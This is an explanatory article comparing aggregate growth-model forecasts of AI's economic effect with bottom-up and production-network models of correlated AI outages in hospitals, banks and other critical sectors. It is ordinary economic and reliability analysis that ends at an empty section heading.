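# Aggregate and bottom-up models of AI in critical sectors

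## The two kinds of model and the question they are asked

Artificial intelligence (AI) is spreading through hospitals, freight networks, power grids and banks, and researchers estimate its effects there with two kinds of mathematical model. Economists mostly use growth models, which describe a whole economy in a few equations, to predict output. Operations researchers, network scientists and financial supervisors model individual supply chains, wards and payment systems, and they study breakdowns at least as closely as gains. The results are hard to compare because the modellers were asking different questions. They conflict most sharply over what to expect when many organisations depend on the same AI, or on AI systems so similar that they fail together.

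*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of American critical infrastructure, describes AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications, while private investment flows to a handful of companies.

A hospital group, its drug suppliers and the bank that lends to all of them might use AI tools that run on models from the same two or three providers. The hospitals use AI to sort incoming patients by urgency, the suppliers use it to forecast orders, and the bank uses it to judge credit and catch fraud. An economist with a growth model would estimate how much labour the tools save, weight the saving by the size of the industries concerned, and report a small gain in output. The hospitals' managers would want to know what happens when the shared service fails and the sorting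 tool, the order system and the fraud checks all go down within a minute of each other. The economist's estimate and the managers' concern can both be valid, since the gain may come every year and the outage once in a decade. A forecast of one contains almost no information about the other.

### Aggregate models, bottom-up models and production networks

An aggregate model represents a whole economy in a few equations, usually to predict output or productivity. AI typically enters as a rise in total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from each unit of labour and capital combined. Economists often estimate the effect of one industry on the whole economy with Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small productivity change in an industry moves GDP by that change times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If hospital sales equal 8% of GDP and AI makes hospitals 2% more productive,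 GDP rises by 0.16%. Published forecasts for the whole economy range from 0.05% to 0.7% of extra TFP a year, according to a review by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues in a policy note on AI and financial stability.

The same arithmetic can estimate the GDP lost in a breakdown, but the theorem behind it covers only small changes. If every hospital closed for one day, the industry would lose 1/365 of its yearly output and GDP would fall by about 0.02%. By that estimate, the country could go seven days a year without hospitals and still come out ahead. The theorem doesn't support this conclusion, because a day without hospital care is a large change. The calculation also counts a missed operation only as a lost sale.

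A bottom-up model represents individual firms, wards, machines or decisions and derives the system's behaviour from them. Suppose nine patients an hour arrive at an emergency department, and staff can sort ten an hour with an AI tool but only seven by hand. A six-hour outage leaves twelve people waiting. Once the tool returns, staff reduce the queue by only one patient an hour, so they need another twelve hours to clear it. The eighteen-hour disruption follows from the three rates and the length of the outage. Many bottom-up models are agent-based models, which simulate many separate decision-makers who follow rules and interact. The modeller has to supply a number or a rule for every part, and a wrong guess about how nurses behave in an outage can produce a convincing result that badly overstates or understates the disruption.

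A production network, a map of which industries or firms buy from which, lies between the two. It covers the whole economy, as a growth model does, but keeps the links between buyers and suppliers. *Systemic cyber risks* (Welburn, 2020), a talk on work at the research institute RAND, describes how Welburn and his colleagues estimated such a network for American firms. For each of the top thousand firms in turn, they imposed a loss equal to 1% of its revenue and traced the damage up to suppliers and down to customers. Losses at Amazon caused the most total damage, followed closely by those at Apple, Comcast and AT&T. Some banks ranked high, but most of the top firms came from other sectors. A growth model with one formula for the whole economy cannot represent the effect of Amazon's position in the network.

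### Three routes to systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole sector or economy stops working, rather than one organisation in it. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) trace the idea from the study of bank failures to AI law. They start from Kaufman and Scott, who contrasted the breakdown of an entire system with "breakdowns in individual parts or components", and from Schwarcz, who emphasised successive losses along a chain of institutions.

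The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues object that smaller systems deep inside critical infrastructure can also do systemic harm. The objection looks right for the hospital group, where the risk depends on how many wards rely on the sorting tool and what they can use instead, and hardly at all on the amount of computation behind the tool.

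Finance researchers have long distinguished problems that spread from problems that strike everywhere at once. *Systemic risk* (De Bandt and Hartmann) treats contagion as central to the concept and also includes simultaneous instability after a common shock. The ECB (2009) lists both and adds a third form, the unravelling of imbalances that have built up over time. For AI, it helps to split simultaneous problems into those where a service stops and those where it keeps running but gives everyone the same wrong answer. Together with contagion, these make three routes.

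The simplest case is an outage at a shared supplier. When the service stops, every hospital, wholesaler and bank that runs on it loses its tool at the same time. The damage depends on what users can switch to. Cecchetti and colleagues call the underlying weakness a lack of substitutability, meaning that a critical service has so few suppliers that the failure of one can threaten the system.

Organisations can also make the same mistake when every service is working. Two hospitals may buy sorting tools from different firms, and both tools may underrate the same unusual symptom because their makers trained them on similar records, though neither hospital has affected the other. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a paper on American banks, calls this "algorithmic coupling". In its formula, the correlation between two banks' AI-driven decisions equals a baseline plus the product of three factors: whether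 the first bank has adopted AI, whether the second has, and how much their vendors overlap. The product is zero if the banks have no vendors in common.

That last implication is probably too optimistic. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) reports research by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, which found that firms with several AI providers can still fail at the same time because apparently separate systems often share infrastructure, data and ways of deciding. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language models acting as market traders, also concludes that using more models from more providers would not remove the main cause of correlated failure.

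The remaining route is the failure cascade, in which one failure causes further failures in the systems that depend on it. For example, a bank's fraud checks could freeze payments, leaving a drug wholesaler unable to pay its haulier and a hospital that never bought any AI short of insulin. Cascades can also return to the system where they began. Grid operators increasingly use AI, as Pendleton and colleagues point out, and AI needs data centres that run on the grid's power.

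Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one shared fault makes several systems fail together, without the failure spreading from one to another. Identical mistakes clearly fit this definition, but supplier outages are harder to classify. In 2016, attackers overwhelmed Dyn, a company that directs internet traffic, and made Amazon, Netflix and Twitter, among others, unreachable. Welburn classes this as a cascade because the websites were Dyn's customers. His example of a common cause is the WannaCry malware, which exploited one software weakness at many firms. A provider's outage starts a cascade if the provider is counted as part of the network, and is a common cause if it is not.

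Concentration, correlated failures and cascading effects are easier to tell apart by their remedies than by their labels. A second supplier protects a hospital against an outage at the first, does little against a mistake that both suppliers' models make, and helps in a cascade only if it does not depend on the firm that failed. Insurers find all three risks hard to price. In *How do we navigate a safe AI transformation*, Zurich places them at the frontier of insurability, where credible figures do not yet exist.

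### One hundred hospitals

Correlated adoption means that many organisations rely on the same AI model, supplier or method, so their errors or outages coincide. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has an AI tool with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, an average of one tool fails per day. The chance that 20 or more fail on the same day is about 2 in 10²⁰, so the average wait for such a day would be millions of times the age of the universe.

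If a tenth of each hospital's risk comes from a fault that all 100 hospitals share, each has a 0.9% daily chance of a failure of its own, and the shared fault disables all of them on 0.1% of days. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. It splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ, so here β = 0.1. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, K. N. Fleming introduced the model in 1975, and it is perhaps the most common method of its kind across industries.

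| | Independent failures | A tenth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals failing per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days on which no hospital fails | 37% | 40% |
| Standard deviation of the daily number | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Chance that 20 or more fail together | about 2 in 10²⁰ | about 1 in 1,000 |

These two worlds look the same in a model that tracks only averages. Experience is not a much better guide. The hospitals with the shared fault have slightly more trouble-free days, and there is a 69% chance that the fault does not appear in a given year. An analyst with one year of records would most likely conclude that those hospitals were safer.

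The correlation matters because losses do not simply add up. A hundred failures on one day do more harm than one failure on each of a hundred days, because when only one hospital's tool fails, ambulances can go to its neighbours. If the neighbours can absorb the patients of up to 19 failing hospitals, the group with independent failures in practice never turns anyone away, while the group with correlated failures does so about once every three years.

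Shared faults also make backups less effective. If a hospital has two tools that each fail on 1% of days, and the failures are independent, both fail on one day in 10,000. If a tenth of each tool's risk comes from a fault they share, both fail nearly eleven times as often. Almost all of those joint failures come from the shared fault, which adding a third tool of the same kind would not remove.

A β of a tenth is high for well-designed machinery but within the range that engineers consider. Rausand and Lundteigen describe two checklists that engineers use to estimate β. The one in the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves, and an older one by Humphreys gives values from 0.1% for the best designs to 30% for the worst. These figures describe redundant equipment in industrial plants, however, and may not apply to software in a hundred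 hospitals.

The assumption that a shared fault always hits every hospital is also crude. If the fault comes twice as often but reaches each hospital with a probability of one half, the average stays at one and about 50 hospitals fail together roughly once in 500 days. This worst case is milder, but an independent model would still rule it out.

The loss of independence can also be expressed as the number of independent units that would vary as much as the group does. For N members with an average pairwise correlation of ρ, that number is N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. The correlation between two of the hospitals is about 0.1, so the hundred vary like nine independent ones, and adding more hospitals never raises the number above about ten. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula to AI agents that manage people's savings. At the present concentration of consumer AI providers,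 the views of these agents vary like those of about two independent investors, however many clients they serve.

Organisations may still benefit from sharing a tool. Welburn compares cloud computing to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis and thinks it lowers the risk of small and moderate shocks but raises the risk of large ones. Suppose a shared service cut each hospital's own failures from 0.9% to 0.4% of days and left the shared fault unchanged. The average number of failures would halve, but days on which all 100 hospitals fail would be as frequent as before. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against judging the use of one algorithm everywhere by a quick analogy with a single-crop field. Their argument concerns decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, so it does not settle the matter of outages, but the same caution applies.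 Whether the shared service is worthwhile depends on how much worse 100 simultaneous failures are than 100 separate ones, which has to be modelled.

### Four tests for a model

A model of AI in a critical sector should correctly predict the size of the average effect, which sector is hit, how bad the worst case is, and how fast it unfolds.

Growth economists mainly study the average effect of AI, but people who study disasters can't ignore it either. A model that counted the harm from outages but not the gains would make every tool look harmful, including one that catches a stroke every week that would otherwise be missed.

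Getting the sector right matters because the same technical fault has very different consequences in different sectors. Pendleton and colleagues observe that when an AI model fails at a bank, a customer may get an unneeded fraud alert, whereas a failed control system at a utility can cut off power or water. Neither a single figure for the whole economy nor a detailed model of one hospital ward shows this difference.

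The worst case concerns tail risk, the chance and size of rare, very large losses. Tail risk needs a separate test, because a model can match ordinary days closely and still miss it. In Kohli's simulated markets, the AI agents barely changed everyday volatility but did affect the worst 1% of five-day price moves. It also matters which route a model includes, because market-wide selling there came mainly from automatic risk rules that triggered together, and spreading clients over more AI providers did not reduce it.

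Cecchetti and colleagues warn that faster systems are harder to stop once something has gone wrong. In a model, how quickly a system recovers can depend on a single assumption. *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) includes a simulation of an American network of about 10,000 firms in which one firm shuts down for 12 time steps and then recovers over the next 30. When the other firms could partly replace a missing input, the typical loss peaked at the end of the shutdown and then largely disappeared. When firms needed every input in fixed proportions, the typical loss kept growing after the first firm had reopened, and in the worst cases output fell almost to nothing.

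## Growth models and their forecasts for AI

Published forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ by a factor of several hundred. In the most cautious forecast, AI adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth for a decade, while in the boldest, the world economy is growing by more than 20% a year as early as 2027. Most of the models describe production as a list of tasks. Their forecasts differ because of a few assumptions about how many tasks AI will take over and how much the remaining ones matter.

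### Production as a list of tasks

In a task-based model, a firm makes its output by completing tasks. A hospital, for example, registers patients, reads scans, sets broken bones and sends out bills. Either people or machines can do each task, and the hospital chooses whichever costs less. AI can make a task cheaper by taking it over completely, as when software drafts the bills, or by helping a worker finish it sooner, as when it marks the suspicious part of a scan. Economists estimate the saving on each task, multiply it by the task's share of the economy's total cost, and add up the results.

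Hulten's theorem justifies the adding up. For a whole economy, the formula is:

growth in TFP = sum over all industries of (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × (industry's productivity growth)

The weights add up to more than one, because steel counts once when a carmaker buys it and again as part of the car. This is not an error. A steelmaker that becomes 1% more efficient saves resources on every tonne, including the tonnes that go into cars. For tasks, the weight is the task's share of GDP, and the formula becomes:

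gain in TFP ≈ share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Neither formula includes the changes people make in response to a saving. When billing becomes cheaper, for example, a hospital may do more of it, move clerks to other work and hire another nurse. These changes add almost nothing to the gain if the saving is small. A well-run hospital has already divided its budget so that the last dollar spent on clerks does as much good as the last dollar spent on nurses, since otherwise its managers would have moved the money. Moving a few more dollars between them therefore gains very little.

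Suppose a task makes up 5% of all costs and becomes 14% cheaper. If firms change nothing about how they work, productivity rises by 0.70%. If they respond strongly, with an elasticity of substitution of two, it rises by 0.81%. Economists can ignore a difference that small. But if the task became free, productivity would rise by 5.3% for firms that changed nothing, while for firms that responded strongly the gain in the model would have no limit. Economists therefore can't ignore how firms respond when savings are very large, and the same is true of very large losses.

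### One formula, two sets of inputs

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applies the task formula to existing estimates. About 20% of GDP comes from tasks that AI could do or speed up, and firms would find AI worth paying for in about 23% of those, or 4.6% of GDP. AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of these tasks. Labour is a little over half of their total cost, so the total cost falls by a little over 14%. Multiplying 4.6% by that saving gives a TFP gain of 0.66% after ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

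Acemoglu considers even this too high. The studies behind the 27% covered tasks that are easy to learn and easy to check. Much of the remaining work depends on context and has no clear measure of success, such as deciding how to treat a patient with several illnesses. Allowing for such work lowers his ten-year figure to less than 0.53%.

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) replied to an earlier version of the paper. They kept its formula but changed three of the four inputs.

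| Input | Acemoglu, 2024 version | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Share of those tasks where AI pays for itself | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Labour cost saved | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Labour's share of cost | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Extra TFP after ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel's result is 0.68 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's. A factor of three comes from the exposure estimate alone, which is 60% in their calculation and 20% in his. The 20% comes from researchers who judged, task by task, whether a language model could save time. The 60% comes from a study that started from the abilities that jobs require. That study gives a share of tasks, not of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume the two are similar.

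The 23% figure comes from a study of computer vision, AI that interprets images, which found that at the prices of the time American firms would profit from automating only that share of suitable tasks. Aghion and Bunel objected that prices would fall. The share would reach about 50% in ten years if prices fell by 22% a year, and about 80% if they halved every year. According to *Economic impact of AI*, a set of summaries by the research organisation Epoch AI, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% every quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. That estimate is based on tests in mathematics, science and games, and a hospital adopting AI also has to pay to reorganise its work. Even so, a forecast that holds the share at 23% for a decade now looks too low.

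Acemoglu averaged two experiments to estimate labour savings. Aghion and Bunel added a third, in which programmers finished a set task much faster with AI. Acemoglu had left it out because the task was so narrow. Aghion and Bunel also ran the formula with every input at its lowest plausible value and then at its highest, which gives a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. That range is probably a better summary of what the formula can establish than either headline number.

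Aghion and Bunel get somewhat higher figures by comparing AI with earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points when electricity spread through European industry in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer and internet boom that began in the mid-1990s. They take these as the likely range for AI. They point out that factories took about thirty years to benefit from electricity, because they first had to replace one central drive shaft with a motor on each machine. In this view, the boost ends when everyone has adopted the technology.

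Other economists estimate the gains industry by industry. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, found that across 65 American industries AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in manual work. An earlier OECD study, *Miracle or Myth*, which includes the sales that industries make to each other, gives 0.25 to 0.6 points. These estimates are still modest, and all of them cover a single round of savings and leave out any speedup in research from AI, which would make further savings possible.

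### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, include that feedback and still find that growth accelerates slowly. Their production function is:

Y = [Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)), with Yᵢ = (machine productivity × machines) + (labour productivity × labour) in task i

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, set at 0.3. Within a task, people and machines replace each other freely, and the cheaper one does the work. More output from one task is a poor substitute for output from another. When σ is 0.3, the exponent inside the brackets is −7/3, so a task's term shrinks towards zero as its output grows. If machines make a task's output infinite, its term drops out of the sum, and the remaining tasks, the weak links, determine total output. With two equally important tasks, doubling the output of one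 raises total output by about 25%, and making it infinite raises the total by only 35%.

The same logic gives a formula for what happens when AI makes some tasks free. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). Jones and Tonetti apply it to software, about 2% of American GDP, and to all the work people could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. They hold output on the other tasks constant, which assumes that the people AI replaces add nothing elsewhere. If those people all moved into the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the inputs already in use, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ) instead. The last column of the table shows this upper limit.

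| Elasticity between tasks | Software becomes free | All computer-based work becomes free | The same, if displaced workers move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | +0.9% | +19% | +78% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | +125% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% | +406% |
| 1 or more | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

The table shows why the forecasts depend so much on σ. They also depend on a factor that gets less attention: whether displaced workers find jobs in other sectors, such as an accountant becoming a nurse, or become unemployed.

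Economists cannot measure the elasticity between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti argue that it cannot exceed the elasticity between labour and capital, which a review of many studies puts at 0.3 on average and two recent papers put at 0.4 to 0.7. They also cite evidence from computers. Chips hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income going to the owners of computing equipment has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper.

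To calibrate the model, Jones and Tonetti worked out how automation has contributed to growth since 1950. They conclude that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kinds of tasks in American business as a whole, and 9.5 points faster in the computer industry. They estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of later TFP growth would not have happened, because better machines would have been limited to a fixed set of tasks.

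These figures depend on how many tasks firms automated in each decade, and nobody has records of that. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and mark which ones machines did in which years, a step they describe as heroic. If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6 points would shrink to 0.1. The estimates have also changed between drafts. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk the two gave in February 2026, reports a gap of 5 points between machines and people.

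To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. Higher output pays for more research, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, and output rises again. They ran the model with two settings.

In the setting based on American business as a whole, AI continues the automation of the past 70 years. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. Whether machines will eventually do every task or people will always have to do 3% of them makes little difference to the forecast for the next 75 years.

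If the whole economy behaved like the computer industry, growth would start at 4.2% a year, pass 6% by 2030 and approach 10% by 2040. In the model, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which in practice means that growth rises until something outside the model stops it. If people must always do some essential tasks, income never becomes infinite in the model.

A single number separates the two outcomes. It measures how strongly one round of growth feeds into the next, and growth explodes if it is above one. Jones and Tonetti approximate it as

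(labour productivity growth + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ current growth

where the automation rate is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. For business as a whole, with rates of 0.5%, 1.7% and 3%, it comes to just under one. For computers, with an automation rate of 4%, it is about two. If σ were 0.4 instead of 0.3, the first figure would be 1.1, and the case that is supposed to represent business as usual would eventually explode too. The change in σ is well within the range of published estimates. An economy so close to the threshold would still accelerate slowly, so the prediction for 2075 is more robust than the prediction for the centuries after it.

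### The case for much faster growth

Epoch AI reached very different results with *GATE* (2025), which also models the economy as a set of tasks. It has three connected parts. In the first, spending on chips and better algorithms becomes computing power, measured in a unit that counts both. In the second, more computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks and supplies more digital workers for each. In the third, output rises and part of it pays for more chips. An imaginary planner chooses the level of investment that maximises the population's long-run consumption.

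Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in *GATE* can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% a year, their definition of explosive, when AI can do 50 to 70%. Computing power is the main reason, because a country can double its stock of chips faster than its workforce, and each chip adds labour. *GATE* includes weak links, with a default setting that corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, roughly twice that of Jones and Tonetti. However, Potlogea and Ho report that even much tighter bottlenecks usually do not prevent the acceleration.

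They also tried three changes that should slow growth. They let AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, made investors unsure how far automation could go, and stopped displaced workers from finding other tasks. With all three in place, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

The model's specific numbers are hard to believe, and its makers agree. With default settings, growth reaches 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. In the model, the ideal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Actual spending on AI data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, by Epoch AI's count. The model's planner knows that automation will succeed, so it invests far more than real companies, which lack that certainty. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI describes the outputs as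 conditional on their assumptions, not as its own forecasts, and considers the numbers much less reliable than the general patterns.

Critics object to what the economists' models leave out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover the whole economy but sets aside the most important channels, above all AI's use in research, which by itself could double productivity growth. This criticism does not apply to Jones and Tonetti, who include research.

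*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) makes more specific objections to Jones and Tonetti's model. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct their research at whichever task was holding them back, where the rewards would be greatest. The model also has no digital workers that firms could add as quickly as they buy chips, and no way for AI to improve AI in particular. Finally, Jones and Tonetti estimate the model's parameters from decades in which machines could not write software or read a medical record, and assume they will stay the same.

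Economists give several reasons why AI could take a long time to transform growth. Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry setting is already an attempt to treat AI as a break with the past, and even there the explosion takes about 40 years, because the last weak links are slow to disappear. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds that a person at a desk today has about 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s but is not 100 million times as productive, since somebody still has to decide what to calculate. Aghion and Bunel observe that an AI can suggest millions of new materials, but laboratories must then test them. Similarly, in a July 2026 report published by Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that millions of automated researchers could still make slow progress if nobody can divide the work among them and combine the results.

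None of this rules out rapid growth. Jones and Tonetti also find that growth explodes if machines take over every task. The two camps differ mainly on what share of the remaining human tasks machines will take over each year. The historical rate is about 2%, and Jones and Tonetti's fast setting uses 4%. The rate for office work could exceed 4%, given how quickly AI has become cheaper and more capable. Care work, building and repair depend on robots, which neither model treats separately.

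### What American productivity data can settle

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to an early report in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In manufacturing it rose by only 0.3%. Over the year to that quarter, output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose by a more ordinary 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

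To explain the strong quarter, the economists quoted in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) pointed to high spending, which raised output, and weak hiring, which held down hours worked. They did not mention AI, though it may have contributed to both, for example if firms that use it hire fewer people. In Epoch AI's survey of 1,106 employed Americans, published in August, one in five said that AI now does work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. The productivity statistics cannot separate AI's effect from other causes.

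Output per hour rises when firms buy more equipment, as they have been doing on a large scale to run AI, whereas total factor productivity (TFP), the measure in most forecasts, is meant to exclude this. Errors in the statistics are also larger than some of the forecast effects. Epoch AI estimates that official figures have understated American GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country. That is more than four times the annual effect that Acemoglu forecasts.

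Small effects on productivity growth take a long time to detect. Suppose productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one point for reasons unrelated to AI, and economists know exactly what average growth would have been without AI. They would need about nine years of data to distinguish Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points from zero at the usual level of confidence, and about 800 years for Acemoglu's 0.07 points.

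Fast growth would be visible much sooner. The computer-industry setting begins with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the recent rate of productivity growth, so it does not describe the American economy as a whole in 2026. The default run of *GATE* would need growth to increase about tenfold within a year or so. Growth could still accelerate later, and a world in which it explodes in 2055 could look much like today's. Several years of growth above 5% would be strong evidence against Acemoglu's forecast and the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two settings.

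### What the models leave out

All of these models include tasks, labour, capital and a saving from AI. The more elaborate ones add research, investment and the cost of expanding too fast, and *GATE* also includes limits on energy and investors' doubts about how far automation can go. None of the models includes outages, shared suppliers, stock shortages or queues.

These omissions follow from how the models work. A typical growth model uses one representative firm to stand for all firms, so it cannot represent two hospitals that depend on the same AI provider. AI enters as an increase in productivity, and the increase is the same whether it comes from one supplier or fifty. Prices adjust until supply equals demand, so there are no shortages of goods such as insulin. The figures are yearly totals, which don't show a queue that lasts 18 hours. Jones and Tonetti also explicitly assume that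 tasks never go back from machines to people. That is sensible for a study of change over decades, but a hospital goes back to sorting patients by hand whenever its AI tool is down.

Leaving out failures and supplier networks is mostly reasonable for a forecast of average growth. In the earlier hospital example, AI adds 0.16% to GDP. Suppose a shared fault also stops every hospital on 0.1% of days. The average loss in sales is 0.008% of GDP, a twentieth of the gain, and an economist could subtract it in one line. Adding a network of suppliers and a set of failure rates would make the model harder to estimate and check, and the average would be almost the same. This kind of accounting can also include harm. Acemoglu, for example, discusses how to treat new tasks with negative value for society, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation.

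The omission can distort the average, though, when the risk of failure changes what firms do. The task formula counts the wages of every worker AI replaces as a saving, but a hospital that needs people to take over during an outage has to keep some of them and pay for their training. If firms kept a quarter of the replaced staff in reserve, Acemoglu's 0.66% would fall to about 0.5%. Firms without a reserve would show the full saving in the productivity statistics and look more efficient until their first long outage.

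The elasticity of 0.3 is also a poor guide to an outage. It describes how firms adapt over years, when they can retrain staff, buy other equipment and change suppliers. In the first hours of an outage a hospital can do almost none of this, so its elasticity is close to zero. The growth models can therefore be right about weak links and still be no use for estimating the cost of a broken one. Jones does note, however, that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they delay its benefits.

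## Production networks and the unequal effects of gains and losses

The weak links that slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's model also determine how much an economy loses when an input disappears. Having more of a cheap input can add little to output even when losing it would stop all other production.

### Gains and losses from one small input

Suppose that firms spend 2% of their costs on one input, such as software, and 98% on everything else, and that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. If the supply of the input changes to x times its normal level and everything else stays the same, output as a share of its normal level is:

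output = 1 ÷ (0.98 + 0.02 ÷ x)

If supply becomes unlimited, the last term falls to zero and output rises to 1/0.98, a gain of 2%. In a May 2026 talk, Jones gave the same 2% gain for an infinite amount of software.

If 90% of the input's supply disappears, the last term grows from 0.02 to 0.2 and output falls by 15%. Hulten's theorem, which multiplies the loss by the input's 2% share, gives a fall of 1.8%. If 99% disappears, output falls by 66%, while the theorem gives 2%. The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities.

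| Change in supply | Hulten's theorem | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited supply | no limit | no limit | +2.0% | +0.9% | 0% |
| 10% lost | −0.2% | −0.2% | −0.2% | −0.2% | −10% |
| 50% lost | −1.0% | −1.4% | −2.0% | −3.3% | −50% |
| 90% lost | −1.8% | −4.5% | −15% | −51% | −90% |
| 99% lost | −2.0% | −8.8% | −66% | −95% | −99% |

A 10% loss reduces output by 0.2% at every elasticity from 0.3 to 1. An economist who had seen only small shortages could not tell from output which column was right.

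The columns differ for large losses because the input becomes more expensive as it gets scarcer. At an elasticity of 0.5, its share of costs rises from 2% to 17% when 90% of the supply is gone, and to 67% when 99% is gone, while the theorem's weight stays at 2%. With gains, the input gets cheaper, so its share shrinks towards zero and each further improvement is worth less.

The input can still be well worth having. Suppose AI makes a service of this kind practically unlimited on normal days but leaves firms with 1% of the old supply during an outage. At an elasticity of 0.5, firms gain overall unless outages take up more than about eleven days a year. At 0.3, the limit is about three days. With outages on 1% of days and an elasticity of 0.5, average output over the year is 1.4% higher than before, but this average does not show that the economy lost two-thirds of its output on three or four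 days.

Jones's remark about weak links and risk reflects the gap between small gains and large losses, since damaging one link of a chain can cause very large losses. His example is an AI with superhuman skill at software engineering, which a criminal could use to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In a hospital that relies on an AI sorting tool, the AI is itself the link that can fail, but the loss is calculated the same way. Jones argues from the logic of weak links and does not simulate any failure.

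### From one input to a whole economy

The economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi worked out the general rule in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019). They added a correction to Hulten's theorem for the way an industry's sales share changes as the industry becomes more or less productive. With output and shocks measured in logarithms, it is:

change in output ≈ (sales share × shock) + ½ × (change in sales share per unit of shock) × shock²

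In the example, the first term alone predicts a 4.5% fall in output after a 90% loss, the same as in the column for an elasticity of one. The correction raises the prediction to 9.3%, still well short of the true 15%. For a 99% loss, the corrected formula predicts a 26% fall, but the true fall is 66%, so even this formula works only for moderately large shocks.

In a whole economy, the correction depends on how easily each industry can replace its inputs, how many suppliers each buyer has, and whether firms further down the chain can find a lost input elsewhere. Industry sizes alone are not enough to calculate it. When inputs are complements, the correction lowers output after both good and bad shocks. If an industry is equally likely to have a big improvement or an equally big setback, average output therefore falls, and deep recessions become more likely than large booms.

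Severe downturns can also happen when every elasticity is exactly one and the correction is zero. In *Microeconomic Origins of Macroeconomic Tail Risks* (2017), Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi showed that the risk then depends on how often single industries suffer extreme shocks. If industry shocks follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, so does GDP, and severe downturns practically never happen. If extreme shocks are more common than that and a few industries are much larger than the rest, severe downturns become far more likely, even though GDP's ordinary fluctuations still roughly follow a normal distribution.

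A small change in the shape of the distribution can make extreme shocks much more common. A normally distributed shock falls five standard deviations below its average about once in 3.5 million draws. Under the Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values for the same standard deviation, this happens about once in 2,400 draws. Extreme shocks to many small industries average out, but those to a dominant industry affect GDP. Faults in a shared AI service are likely to cause extreme shocks, since they cause no harm on most days and affect everyone on a few.

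### The average cost of complementary inputs

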